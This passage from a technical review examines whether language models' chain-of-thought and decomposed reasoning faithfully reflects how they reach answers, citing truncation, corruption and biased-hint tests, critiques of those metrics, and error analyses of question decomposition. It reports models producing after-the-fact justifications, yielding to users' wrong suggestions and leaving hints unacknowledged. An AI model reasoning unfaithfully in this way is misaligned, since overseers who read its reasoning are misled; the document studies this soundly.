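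Two of the tests come from work that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic released at the same time. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning short at every step, starting with no reasoning at all, and each time had the model answer from what was left. If it gives the same answer with half of its reasoning as with all of it, it probably didn't need the other half. Let x be the fraction of the reasoning provided and s the percentage of answers that match the full-reasoning answer. The truncation score is approximately the area between the curve of s and a horizontal line at 100:

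```
score ≈ Σ (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) × [(100 − sₖ) + (100 − sₖ₊₁)] / 2
```

This is the average percentage of answers that differ from the final one as x runs from 0 to 1. A score of zero would mean the model gave its final answer before reading any reasoning.

In the corruption test, the model adds a mistake to one step, rewrites the rest of the reasoning from that point, and answers again. The score is the percentage of answers that change. The third test, from Turpin and colleagues, uses a misleading hint in which the user says that a particular wrong option is probably correct but asks for the model's view. The score is the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

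| Test | CoT | CoT decomposition | Factored | Effect of subquestion format | Effect of separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 | +0.9 | +8.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 | +19.1 | +4.9 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 | +7.8 | −19.9 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions and subanswers in one call accounts for about 80% of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, but about 90% of the increase on the truncation test appears only when the model answers each subquestion in a separate call. The question-and-answer format makes the model more susceptible to a wrong suggestion, while separate calls make it much less susceptible.

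A model can probably recover from a gap in its reasoning more easily than from a mistake. If the reasoning about The Shins and Paramore stops after the first date, the model may still supply the second. If the reasoning gives a wrong second date, the model has to contradict it to answer correctly. This would explain why CoT decomposition is barely more sensitive than CoT to truncation but three times as sensitive to mistakes.

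The planted mistakes aren't equivalent across methods, though. In a chain of thought, the model alters a whole statement, which may be background that the answer doesn't depend on. In the decomposed methods, it always alters the answer to a subquestion, which is more likely to matter. A chain of thought can also recover from a mistake. In one example, the altered step is that seeing a full moon can turn a person into a werewolf, but the chain reaches the conclusion two steps later that nothing special happens, and the answer stays the same. On the other hand, in the prompt that plants mistakes in CoT decomposition, one of the three worked examples leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model may therefore have left some other answers correct too, which would make CoT decomposition look less sensitive than it is.

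Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that proportion holds for factored decomposition, its answers changed only about half as often (33.6%) as they would have if the model had fully relied on its subanswers. So in many cases the final call still reached its original answer after a serious mistake, despite the instruction to defer to the subanswers.

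### The wrong suggestion

Isolation helps most clearly when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a single call, the suggestion stays in the context while the model reasons, and the researchers found no mention of it in the reasoning they checked. In factored decomposition, the calls that answer subquestions normally don't contain the suggestion, so they can return facts that count against it.

CoT decomposition lost 29.1 points to the suggestion, more than either CoT or the few-shot baseline, which lost 16.6. The subquestion format therefore gave no protection by itself. A model that tends to agree with the user can apparently produce subquestions and subanswers that fit the user's suggestion, although the averages don't show how it does this.

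Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points. The model sees the suggestion when it writes the subquestions, and the suggestion can influence it again in the final call. Some of the protection may also come from the instruction to defer to the subanswers, which effectively tells the model to trust them over the user. CoT decomposition had no such instruction. Using the factored method's final prompt with the subquestions and subanswers from CoT decomposition would show how much the instruction contributes.

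The researchers also tested a second type of bias. They rearranged the answer choices so that the correct one in every worked example was A, then tested the model on questions where it wasn't. CoT lost 1.2 points, CoT decomposition lost 2.8 and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which they attribute to noise. None of the three methods was much affected, so isolation had little bias to remove. The few-shot baseline lost 7.1 points. The paper's summary table lists the baseline's average loss over the two biases as 10.5 points, but 16.6 and 7.1 average 11.9. The averages for the other methods are correct, so this is probably a small slip.

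CoT decomposition thus does worse than CoT on the suggestion test and better on the corruption test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it more faithful overall by rescaling and averaging the scores, but acknowledge having no view on which score matters most. Giving the suggestion test more weight would reverse the ranking.

### More dependence, but not better answers

If the final answer depends more on the subanswers, the reasoning may be sounder, or the final call may just have less other information to use. In a chain of thought, the prompt for the final call usually contains an argument that already names an option, while in factored decomposition it contains a list of short facts and an instruction to trust them.

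Accuracy offers a way to compare these explanations. Suppose that each method's final call, when it gets no reasoning at all, is as accurate as the few-shot baseline. Suppose also that the answers match the final ones more often as the model sees more reasoning. Then the share of answers that change between no reasoning and full reasoning is at least as large as the truncation score. If no answer changes from one wrong option to another, the smallest possible shares are:

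| Method | Answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 10.8% | 8.55% | 2.25% | 6.3 points |
| Factored | 20.5% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 2.1 points |

On these assumptions, a chain of thought corrects almost four answers for every one it makes wrong, while the isolated subanswers make nearly as many answers wrong as they correct. The model gains less from the subanswers even though it relies on them more.

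The numbers are only illustrative. Changes between two wrong options are impossible on the yes/no questions but could be common on the others, which would reduce the number of spoiled answers. The factored method's final call may also do worse than the few-shot baseline when its list is empty, because it is prompted to rely on subanswers that aren't there. If so, the true gain from the subanswers is larger than 2.1 points. Someone with the individual answers could count the changes directly.

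The paper's appendix has another case in which isolation improves a score for the wrong reason. Users introduce themselves as holding certain views and then ask a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored their views would disagree with them about half the time. With factored decomposition, the model disagreed in 14.7% of its answers, compared with 4.7% for CoT and 5.2% for CoT decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that this higher score isn't clear evidence of greater faithfulness, despite its resemblance to the result of the suggestion test. They found that the model openly reasoned about the user's views, so it wasn't hiding their influence. They also found that the factored method probably disagreed more often because its subquestions were too badly phrased to elicit the user's views, so the model lacked the information that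 would have biased its answer.

### Criticism of the tests

Later research has cast doubt on whether the truncation and corruption tests measure faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a shortcut that Lanham and colleagues had used in place of the full tests, which was to measure how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues took a high rate as a sign that the reasoning made no difference. This rate closely predicts the truncation and corruption results, so problems with the shortcut may also affect the full tests.

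Bentham and colleagues applied the shortcut to three families of open models and noticed that weak models often pick the same letter regardless of the question, which makes them look unfaithful when they are only guessing. To correct for this, they divided the score by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. A model that knows the answer can give it with or without reasoning, so its reasoning is scored as unfaithful because the model is good at the task.

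This criticism doesn't apply directly, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared prompts on the same model, so differences in ability between models can't explain why factored decomposition scored higher. But the truncation score still depends on what the final call could have worked out without the missing text. On OpenBookQA, for example, the model answers 88% of questions correctly without reasoning, and altering its reasoning had the smallest effect there, whichever method it used.

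Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the metrics on cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. They made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons, mostly by putting altered facts into its context. For example, the altered fact is that Rihanna is a researcher in one version and a lawyer in the other, so both versions answer that she is not a singer. For each version, a good metric should score an explanation that matches that version's altered fact higher than one that matches the other version's. Guessing would get this right half the time.

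One of Zaman and Srivastava's four tasks used 200 multi-step questions from StrategyQA, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used. Truncation picked the right explanation for 49.0% of these questions with one model and 46.5% with the other, while corruption picked it for 44.0% and 55.0%. None of these results is significantly better than guessing. On a simple fact-checking task, truncation reached 75.2% with one model but only 41.6% with the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a cut-off explanation may be so unusual an input that the model's answer changes for that reason alone.

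These models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and the paired explanations for multi-step questions are hard to tell apart because they share some steps. The test also used ready-made explanations rather than subquestions and subanswers. It shows that the metrics can fail on multi-step questions, but they might still work better with factored decomposition, since cutting a list between two items leaves readable text.

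The most damaging result is that a related metric can score unfaithful chains of thought higher than faithful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics with human judgements of whether a chain was faithful. One metric removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A randomly chosen faithful chain should usually score higher on it than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, but did so only 35% of the time. The figure was 37% for another metric, closer to the truncation test, that tracks how much the answer shifts as each step is added.

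Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can rebuild the answer when a step is missing, so the metric scores its reasoning as unnecessary. A justification built around a fixed answer may fail when a step is missing, so the metric scores it as faithful. On correct answers, chains that the annotators considered faithful scored 0.23 on average, and chains they considered after-the-fact justifications scored 0.41. The annotators could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced their judgements, and the result covers two open models with seven or eight billion parameters. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar reversal, where one of its measures of whether an answer needs the reasoning ranked two models in the wrong order.

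Angdembay and colleagues say that the step-removal metric measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. That is still useful for judging whether hard problems split. A third of the factored answers changed when one subanswer was wrong, so the separate calls must have influenced the result in those cases, whether or not the subanswers were faithful. But subanswers can influence the result without being good, and the accuracy figures suggest that many weren't.

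Decomposition allows a stricter test than counting changed answers. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that an answer can agree with the reasoning before it without depending on it, because the model may have reached it by a shortcut. Its test changes the intermediate result and uses ordinary code to compute which answer should follow. The model passes only if its answers are right for both the original and the changed result. For The Shins and Paramore, this would mean changing Paramore's date from 2004 to 1990 and checking that the answer goes from yes to no. The corruption test used by Radhakrishnan and colleagues counts any change, including a switch to an option that the altered subanswers don't support.

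Accuracy can also distort a comparison between methods, because reasoning that corrects more answers also changes more of them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids this by including only questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. It then removes the concepts inside the model that both cases share and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Restricting the factored comparison in the same way would show whether the final call uses the subanswers even when it doesn't need them.

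### Models trained to reason

All the results for factored decomposition come from one 2023 model, which was not trained to reason at length before answering. Such training seems to make single chains of thought more faithful, so it might reduce the advantage of separate calls. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but they still produced after-the-fact justifications, even on questions that were not designed to mislead them.

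*Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several developers with hints about the answer and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged the influence. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% under a different automatic method. The two results differed most, by 43 percentage points, for hints in which a user expresses an opinion. Models also acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. Wrong suggestions from users, the problem that isolation reduced most in 2023, therefore still affect reasoning models, though it is hard to say how often the models fail to mention them.

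Researchers also disagree about whether a model has to mention a hint for its reasoning to be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a hint can influence which steps the model writes and those steps can still produce the answer. On this view, the 21.3 points that CoT lost to a wrong suggestion show that its reasoning was biased, but not that the model ignored that reasoning. Isolating the answering calls defends against the bias whether or not the reasoning counts as faithful.

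## Error analyses and supplied decompositions

When a decomposed method gives a wrong answer, the model may have split the question badly, answered a subquestion wrongly, or combined correct subanswers wrongly. Accuracy scores don't show which of these happened. Researchers have tried to find out by reading failed runs and by replacing one part of the system at a time, sometimes using a split written by a person instead of the model's.

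### Sorting the failures

Dua and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from successive prompting on DROP in each of two settings. In the first, GPT-J worked from examples in its prompt. In the second, a model trained for the task wrote and answered the simple questions. Zhou and colleagues read 20 wrong DROP answers from least-to-most prompting. The failures divide as follows:

| System | Failures read | Bad split | Wrong subanswer | Other |
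|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive prompting, examples only | 50 | 15 | 20 | 14 with an uncovered type of reasoning |
| Successive prompting, trained | 50 | 15 | 11 | 23 with an uncovered type of reasoning |
| Least-to-most prompting | 20 | 4 | 13 | 3 with a wrong reference answer |

The published percentages for successive prompting add up to 98% in both settings, so one failure is missing from each of those rows.

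Of the 17 least-to-most failures where the reference answer was right, 13 came from a wrong subanswer. For example, one question asks what percentage of a city's people did not belong to two or more races in 2000. The model correctly split this into finding the percentage who did and subtracting it from 100. But it added the correct figure, 2.18%, to an unrelated 3.64% from the same sentence, so its final answer was wrong even though it subtracted correctly. The other four failures came from bad splits, including one where the only subquestion was the original question in a different word order.

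Successive prompting seems to fail for a wider range of reasons, but its "uncovered" failures are hard to tell apart from bad splits. They occur on questions that need a combination of operations missing from the artificial questions Dua and colleagues generated. For example, finding the two quarters in which Stephen Gostkowski kicked only one field goal requires counting his field goals in each quarter and then selecting quarters by the count. The trained system listed his three field goals, asked in which quarter he made the 38-yard one, and answered with that quarter, never finding a plan that fit the question. If failures like this count as bad splits, splitting accounts for 29 of the 50 failures in the first setting and 38 in the second.

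The two systems also failed at different rates, which the table doesn't show. F1 gives partial credit, but if we treat the scores of 30.8 and 51.3 as rough percentages of questions answered correctly, then out of every 100 questions, training reduced failures from wrong subanswers from about 28 to 11 and failures from bad splits from about 21 to 15. Failures from uncovered types went from about 19 to 22, which is no real change with samples this small. Training therefore helped mostly with answering subquestions.

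One run can contain several mistakes, so the counts depend on which mistake the reader blames. For "How many of the personnel were not civil servants?", the prompted system first repeated the whole question and got 1,176, the number who *were* civil servants. It then asked for the difference between 100 and 1,176, as if 1,176 were a percentage, and answered 1,111 instead of 1,076. This run has a bad split, a wrong subanswer and a wrong subtraction. The trained system asked for the total and for the number of civil servants, and subtracted correctly.

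The error categories also depend on how a method works. On the task of joining letters from given positions, Khot and colleagues found only subtask errors in decomposed prompting, partly because the plan is the same for every name and a separate handler does the joining. In one failure, that handler received five correct letters but joined them without the spaces. In least-to-most prompting, joining is part of every step. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures at each of two list lengths on the last-letter task, using a two-example prompt. They found joining errors in 13 of the failures with four words and 19 of those with 12 words, but wrong letters in only two and one, respectively. A joining error is therefore classified as a subtask error in the first analysis and a recombination error in the second.

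### Replacing one part at a time

Swapping parts avoids the problem of assigning blame by hand. In the swaps by Dua and colleagues, training both halves of successive prompting raised F1 by much more than the two separate gains added together. Some of the extra gain is to be expected, because a question needs both a usable split and correct subanswers. If the gains from the trained question-writer (30.8 to 31.4) and the trained answerer (30.8 to 40.3) simply multiplied, the score would be:

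```
30.8 × (31.4 / 30.8) × (40.3 / 30.8) ≈ 41.1
```

The actual score was 51.3. The other ten points seem to reflect how well the trained question-splitter and answerer suited each other. One shared model did both jobs and learned them from the same annotated questions, so it had practised answering the kind of simple question it wrote. A split can therefore work well for one answerer and poorly for another, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether the split or the answerer is at fault.

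Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, ran a larger set of swaps. Either GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters, wrote up to three subquestions. One of the two models then answered the subquestions and the original question in a single call. The researchers also trained copies of Vicuna to imitate either GPT-3.5's subquestions or its solutions. They used GSM8K, DROP and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two simpler ones. The scores, which are F1 for DROP and accuracy for the others, were:

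| Subquestions from | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's subquestions | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| None | Vicuna | 9.4 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
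| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on GPT-3.5's solutions | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Compared with using GPT-3.5 for both roles, having Vicuna write the subquestions lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while having it do the solving lowered them by 22 to 37. Training closed most of the gap in writing subquestions. It closed only part of the solving gap on GSM8K, and on DROP the trained solver did worse than the untrained one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a small model can learn to split questions more easily than to solve them, because solving takes much more knowledge.

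The solving call contained the whole question, so GPT-3.5 could answer without relying on bad subquestions. For a question about how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, Vicuna generated subquestions about which teams had played, what the scores were and who led at the end. These don't help much, and Vicuna's subquestions lowered the score by 8.6 points on DROP but by only 2.2 on GSM8K. Three subquestions can't spell out every step of a problem that needs five or more, so GPT-3.5 probably did much of the splitting itself while solving. We can therefore learn less about GSM8K plans from this experiment than the small loss suggests.

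The jump from 20.3 to 65.1 on GSM8K isn't good evidence for splitting either. The researchers estimate that solving cost dozens of times as much with subquestions as without, which suggests that the baseline wrote little or no reasoning. A chain of thought of similar length would be a fairer baseline.

Wu and colleagues also tried writing each subquestion after the previous one was answered, as successive prompting does, and saw no gain on mathematics or reading. They think writing the subquestions and answering them are fairly independent in these tasks. But a solver that sees everything can work from a list written in advance even if its later subquestions are vague, so the result doesn't show that isolated calls would have succeeded with the same lists.

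Training the parts separately also avoids a problem that Wei, Lawrie and colleagues point out. If a reading model answers the steps in order, with each answer copied into the next question as text, training on the final answer can correct only the last step. A wrong first subanswer then goes uncorrected unless someone supplies the right one.

### Splits written by people

If a model fails because it can't find the right split, it should succeed when given one. Zhou and colleagues report that almost every GSM8K problem that least-to-most prompting failed to solve "can be eventually solved" with a decomposition written by hand. "Eventually" suggests that some problems took more than one attempt. A person who knows that the model failed, and how, can also adjust the split until it works. A stricter test would use splits from people who hadn't seen the failures, allow one attempt per split, and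 compare the results with the model's second attempts using its own splits.

A broader test came from Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* They took 50 random questions from each of eight datasets and split them by hand. GPT-3 answered the parts, except that a calculator handled arithmetic and comparisons. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Type of question | Original question | Human-written split | Gain |
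|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Several facts from a text | 72.0 | 78.5 | 6.6 |
| QASC | Science, multiple choice | 75.2 | 89.5 | 14.3 |
| MultiRC | Reading | 64.4 | 80.7 | 16.4 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 61.8 | 78.8 | 17.0 |
| BREAK | Reading | 66.8 | 84.5 | 17.7 |
| StrategyQA | Unstated reasoning steps | 63.2 | 84.6 | 21.5 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 53.0 | 78.2 | 25.2 |
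| MathQA | Mathematics, multiple choice | 31.1 | 82.5 | 51.4 |

Scores rose on every dataset, but the smaller gains are weak evidence because so few questions were tested. On HotpotQA, the share of exact matches rose from 70% to 76%, which is three more questions out of 50.

The largest gain, 51 points on MathQA, is the least informative because it mostly shows that a calculator can produce the answer when the formula is supplied. One problem asks for the length of a train that travels at 180 km/h and passes a pole in six seconds. The supplied "subquestions" are to multiply 0.2778 by 180 and then multiply the result by six. Both are already in the calculator's format, so the language model has nothing left to do. Patel and colleagues took these steps from the formula that the dataset provides with each problem.

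The StrategyQA splits supply ideas rather than formulas. The question of whether mail carriers need multiple uniforms is split into what seasons they work through and whether a person needs several pieces of clothing to get through all of those seasons. GPT-3 answered the original question wrongly and both subquestions correctly. But a person had to think of the seasons, and the rest takes only everyday knowledge.

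On HotpotQA, splits often follow directly from the question's wording. For example, the question of whether John O'Hara and Rabindranath Tagore had the same nationality splits into a subquestion about each man's nationality and a comparison. The person writing the split contributes almost no reasoning here, and the gain is the smallest of the eight datasets. This fits the idea that supplied splits help more when they contain more of the solution, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

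### People's splits and the model's own

Patel and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the splits for three of the datasets, after showing it some of the human ones. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, answered the subquestions. It had also answered the human-written ones, so the two sources can be compared. The F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Original question | Human-written split | Original question, GPT-3 experiment | GPT-3's split |
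|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32.1 | 49.5 | 32.7 | 14.1 |
| DROP | 25.6 | 66.1 | 22.8 | 3.8 |
| SVAMP | 2.0 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 17.4 |

The baselines differ slightly, probably because the two experiments used different questions, but the contrast is still large. Human splits helped on all three datasets, while GPT-3's splits made RoBERTa much worse on two of them. For this pair of models, finding the split was a serious obstacle.

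GPT-3 often chose the wrong arithmetic for the last subquestion. Asked how many yards longer the longest touchdown pass was than the shortest, it planned to find the greater of two lengths instead of the difference between them. Asked for the date of the first battle against Guadalajara, it generated subquestions about when Christian forces had retaken the city and who had led them, then listed both answers without any operation. Some of the errors may also come from the strict format the calculator required. RoBERTa couldn't repair such plans because it could only copy answers from a passage. GPT-3.5 in Wu and colleagues' experiments could make up for poor subquestions because it was given the whole question and could reason about it.

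### Whether knowing the split means having the solution

These results give some support to Zhou and colleagues' remark that breaking a problem into subproblems we can solve amounts to solving it. In their example about Kody's age, the plan is to find Mohamed's age, his age four years ago and Kody's age four years ago. The solver then only has to double 30, subtract four, halve the result and add four. The difficult part was seeing the need to work back four years and then return to the present, and the plan already does this. A model that succeeds with this plan has shown only that it can do simple arithmetic.

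However, the remark depends on the words "we can solve", and models differ in what they can solve. Vicuna solved 28.1% of GSM8K problems with GPT-3.5's subquestions and 28.5% with its own. The better subquestions didn't help because Vicuna couldn't reliably answer them. On DROP, most of the least-to-most failures occurred even though the plan was sensible, so much of the difficulty of reading questions can remain after someone has supplied the split.

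On problems like Kody's age, though, most of the difficulty is in finding the split, and success with a supplied split doesn't show whether the model can find one itself.

Small models can learn to produce good plans, but in the training experiment they learn from plans that a larger model has already written. Wu and colleagues compare this to learning a physics theorem in class, which is much easier than discovering it from observations. They suggest that large models acquire the skill from vast amounts of text and that a few demonstrations are enough to pass it on to smaller models.

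It is unclear how widely a learned skill of splitting questions applies. Zhou and colleagues found that it can be hard to generalise even within mathematics, let alone from mathematics to questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Wu and colleagues report good transfer between tasks. Their copy of Vicuna trained only on GSM8K splits generated subquestions about how many field goals each team had kicked in the first half, exactly as the copy trained on DROP did. Both findings can be right, because the field-goal question can be split by following its wording, much like a sum in a word problem, whereas the laptop question requires thinking of a relevant fact, such as when the laptop was invented.

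### Combining the answers

Neither analysis of DROP failures has a separate category for mistakes in combining subanswers, and neither method has a separate type of call for that step. Such mistakes would therefore be counted as bad splits or wrong subanswers.

Patel and colleagues found that most errors with human-written splits began in one subanswer and carried through to the final answer. Asked how many cities Venice tried to take, GPT-3 listed 13, including three that the Ottomans had attacked, and then counted them as 14. The reference answer is ten, but its list omits Herceg Novi, which Venice successfully besieged, according to the passage. Splitting exposed an ambiguity already present in another question, which asks for the birth date of one of the founders of the Congo Reform Association. GPT-3 named a real founder and gave his birth year as 1861, which matches the passage, but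 the dataset accepts only a different founder's birth date.

A different line of research asks whether a model can combine facts that it knows separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) builds on work from 2022 by Press and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 models questions that needed two facts about celebrities or other encyclopaedic subjects. They found that models often knew both facts but failed the combined question, and called this the compositionality gap. For a book x, let f(x) be its author and g(f(x)) the author's year of birth. The gap is the share of examples where:

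```
x    → f(x)       is right
f(x) → g(f(x))    is right
x    → g(f(x))    is wrong
```

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* confirms the gap in newer models, mainly from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The tasks include answering factual questions about books and parks, giving the Spanish word for a word's opposite, and adding 100 to a number, then doubling the result. The models saw example inputs and outputs and had to answer without written reasoning.

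A decomposed method with the right split would succeed on every example in the gap if its two calls gave the same answers as before. The first call would name the author, and the second would receive that name and give the year. Both answers are correct by the definition of the gap. The gap therefore measures how many more questions a model could answer correctly by writing down the intermediate answer. But a model also writes down that answer in a chain of thought, so the gap doesn't show that the two steps need separate calls.

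The definition also makes it hard to compare models. If a model gets both steps right on 30% of the examples, its gap can't exceed 30%, however badly it combines facts. A model that gets both steps right more often can have a larger gap even if it combines facts just as well. To compare models of different sizes, you would divide the gap by the share of examples where both steps are right.

A trained recomposition step may also tolerate imperfect splits. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) had a model generate five candidate splits for each question and ranked them by probability. They trained a recomposition model on the splits of each rank, and F1 dropped only a little for the lower ranks. They take this as a sign that the lower-ranked splits were still useful, but the recomposition model may instead have learned not to rely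 on them much.

### A question that resists splitting

Some questions have no obvious split into subquestions, even for a person. Dua and colleagues give the example "Which port did the Korean immigrants leave first Chemulpo or Veracruz?" In the passage, the immigrants left Chemulpo in 1905, later took a train to Veracruz, and boarded another boat there.

The natural way to split a question about which event came first is to find both dates and compare them. Only the trained system did this. It got 1905 for both ports, found that 1905 is not less than 1905, and answered Veracruz, which was wrong. The prompted system asked for the first date, then repeated the original question and got the correct answer, Chemulpo. Chain of thought also answered Chemulpo, by stating that the immigrants had left from there. The researchers mark the reasoning behind both correct answers as faulty.

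The question can be split. One could ask what the immigrants did after leaving Chemulpo, find that they went to Veracruz, and conclude that they must have left Chemulpo first. But nobody could choose this subquestion from the question's wording alone, because it depends on how the passage happens to express the order. Finding the split is therefore hard to separate from reading the passage here. A decomposer without access to the passage, like the one Khot and colleagues used for CommaQA, would probably generate subquestions about dates as well.

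### How finely to split

Smaller subquestions are easier, but each one adds another chance of error. Suppose a model answers a whole question correctly with probability q, and a split has n parts that it answers correctly with probability p each. If every part must be right and the errors are independent, splitting helps only when:

```
pⁿ > q,   or   p > q^(1/n)
```

At q = 0.75, each part must be right more than 91% of the time in a three-part split, and more than 94% in a five-part split. If a better model raises q to 0.95, each of the three parts must be right more than 98% of the time. This is one reason the best size for a subquestion changes as models improve, as Dua and colleagues expected.

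Patel and colleagues saw this trade-off in their results. They compared questions with two, three, four and five subquestions on HotpotQA and SVAMP, and found no direct relation between the number of subquestions and the improvement. They also recommend fitting the split to the model, since RoBERTa needs small subquestions whose answers appear word for word in the passage, while GPT-3 can handle larger ones. The human-written splits were meant for GPT-3, so RoBERTa might have gained more from finer ones.

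On CommaQA, Khot and colleagues call decomposed prompting "finer" when it uses three specialised handlers instead of one. The finer version did slightly better, but both versions asked the same subquestions, so the result doesn't show how small a subquestion should be.

Some questions are best left whole. Patel and colleagues give the example "Which country is New York in?", which is hard to break down further, and note that deciding which questions to split is a problem in its own right. Wu and colleagues let the model decide, instructing it to write "No decomposition" when a question didn't need splitting, but their instruction also capped the list at three subquestions.

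## Mathematical results on which problems can be split

When a model splits a problem into subquestions and fails to solve it, an experiment often can't show whether a better split exists. If the problem is exactly defined, mathematicians can sometimes determine this without running a model. Their results describe what an ideal solver could do, so they don't depend on how well a particular model writes or answers subquestions.

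### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph shows the steps in a way of solving a problem, with an arrow from each step to any later step that uses its result. The graph's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, and its width is the largest number of steps that can run at once. The amount of information that passes along each arrow also matters.

The question about The Shins and Paramore has a graph with a width of two and a depth of two, since a solver can look up both dates at once and then compare them. The field-goal question has a width of one and a depth of three. Extra helpers would save time on the bands but not on the field goals. If w helpers share the work and every step takes one unit of time, then:

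```
time ≥ depth
time ≥ (number of steps) / w
```

A graph describes one procedure for solving a problem, though, and the same problem can have several. *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists division as a task without parallel subtasks, which is true of the long division taught in schools. But *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a circuit can divide numbers of any length in a fixed number of parallel stages. You can prove that a problem splits by finding one shallow graph, but proving that it doesn't is much harder because you have to rule out every possible one.

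### Five cups and eight swaps

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups in a row, at position 2, and someone then swaps pairs of cups eight times. This is where the ball is after each swap:

```
swap:     1↔2  2↔4  1↔5  3↔4  |  2↔5  1↔3  4↔5  2↔3
ball at:   1    1    5    5   |   2    2    2    3
```

Following the ball through the swaps in order takes eight steps, and each step passes on only the ball's position, a number from 1 to 5. A fresh call could do any step if its prompt contained the current position and the next swap. In this order, though, the steps can't run in parallel, because each needs the position from the one before.

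Now suppose two helpers take four swaps each and start at the same time. The helper with the later swaps doesn't know that the ball will arrive at position 5, so it has to work out where the ball would end up from every position. If nobody has told the other helper where the ball starts, it has to do the same:

```
from position:      1  2  3  4  5
after swaps 1–4:    3  5  4  2  1
after swaps 5–8:    2  4  1  5  3
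```

To combine the maps, look up 2 in the upper one, which gives 5, and then look up 5 in the lower one, which gives 3. This takes four steps and a look-up instead of eight steps. The cost is extra work and longer messages. A position is one of five possibilities, or about 2.3 bits of information. A map is one of 60, or about 5.9 bits. (There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, but an even number of swaps can produce only half of them.)

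Eight helpers could each turn one swap into a map, then merge neighbouring maps in pairs, going from eight maps to four, two and one in three rounds. This works because neighbouring maps can be merged in any sequence, as long as the maps themselves stay in order. Merging the maps for 1,024 swaps would take only ten rounds.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study problems of this kind as state tracking, which also includes following the moves in a chess game. When w model calls split N moves among them, their method takes time proportional to N/w + log w. Ignoring constant factors, 1,024 swaps take 32 + 5 = 37 units of time with 32 calls, compared with 1,024 units with one call.

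The cup problem takes little extra work to split because the ball has only five possible positions. With 52 cups, a position would still take under six bits, but a map of where each position ends up could take about 225. In a question about the world, the earlier answer may be any name. A call that looked up the country of Lost Gravity's manufacturer before the manufacturer was known would have to list the country of every company that might have built the ride, so it makes much more sense to wait for the name.

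### Problems believed to be inherently serial

For some exactly defined problems, no known summary is small enough to make such a split worthwhile. The standard example is evaluating a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate takes one or two values, each 0 or 1, and produces another. Given the circuit and its inputs, the solver has to find the final output.

We could try the same trick as with the cups and cut the circuit in half. The helper with the later gates would need a table with one row for every combination of values on the wires that cross the cut. Five wires need only 32 rows, but 100 wires need 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. The trick is therefore impractical for large circuits in general, although a cleverer one might exist.

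Computer scientists describe this situation with two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. NC, which includes the cups problem, contains the problems that many processors can solve together in much less time, which grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length. The number of processors must also stay below a fixed power of the length. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer could do the work of all the processors in turn.

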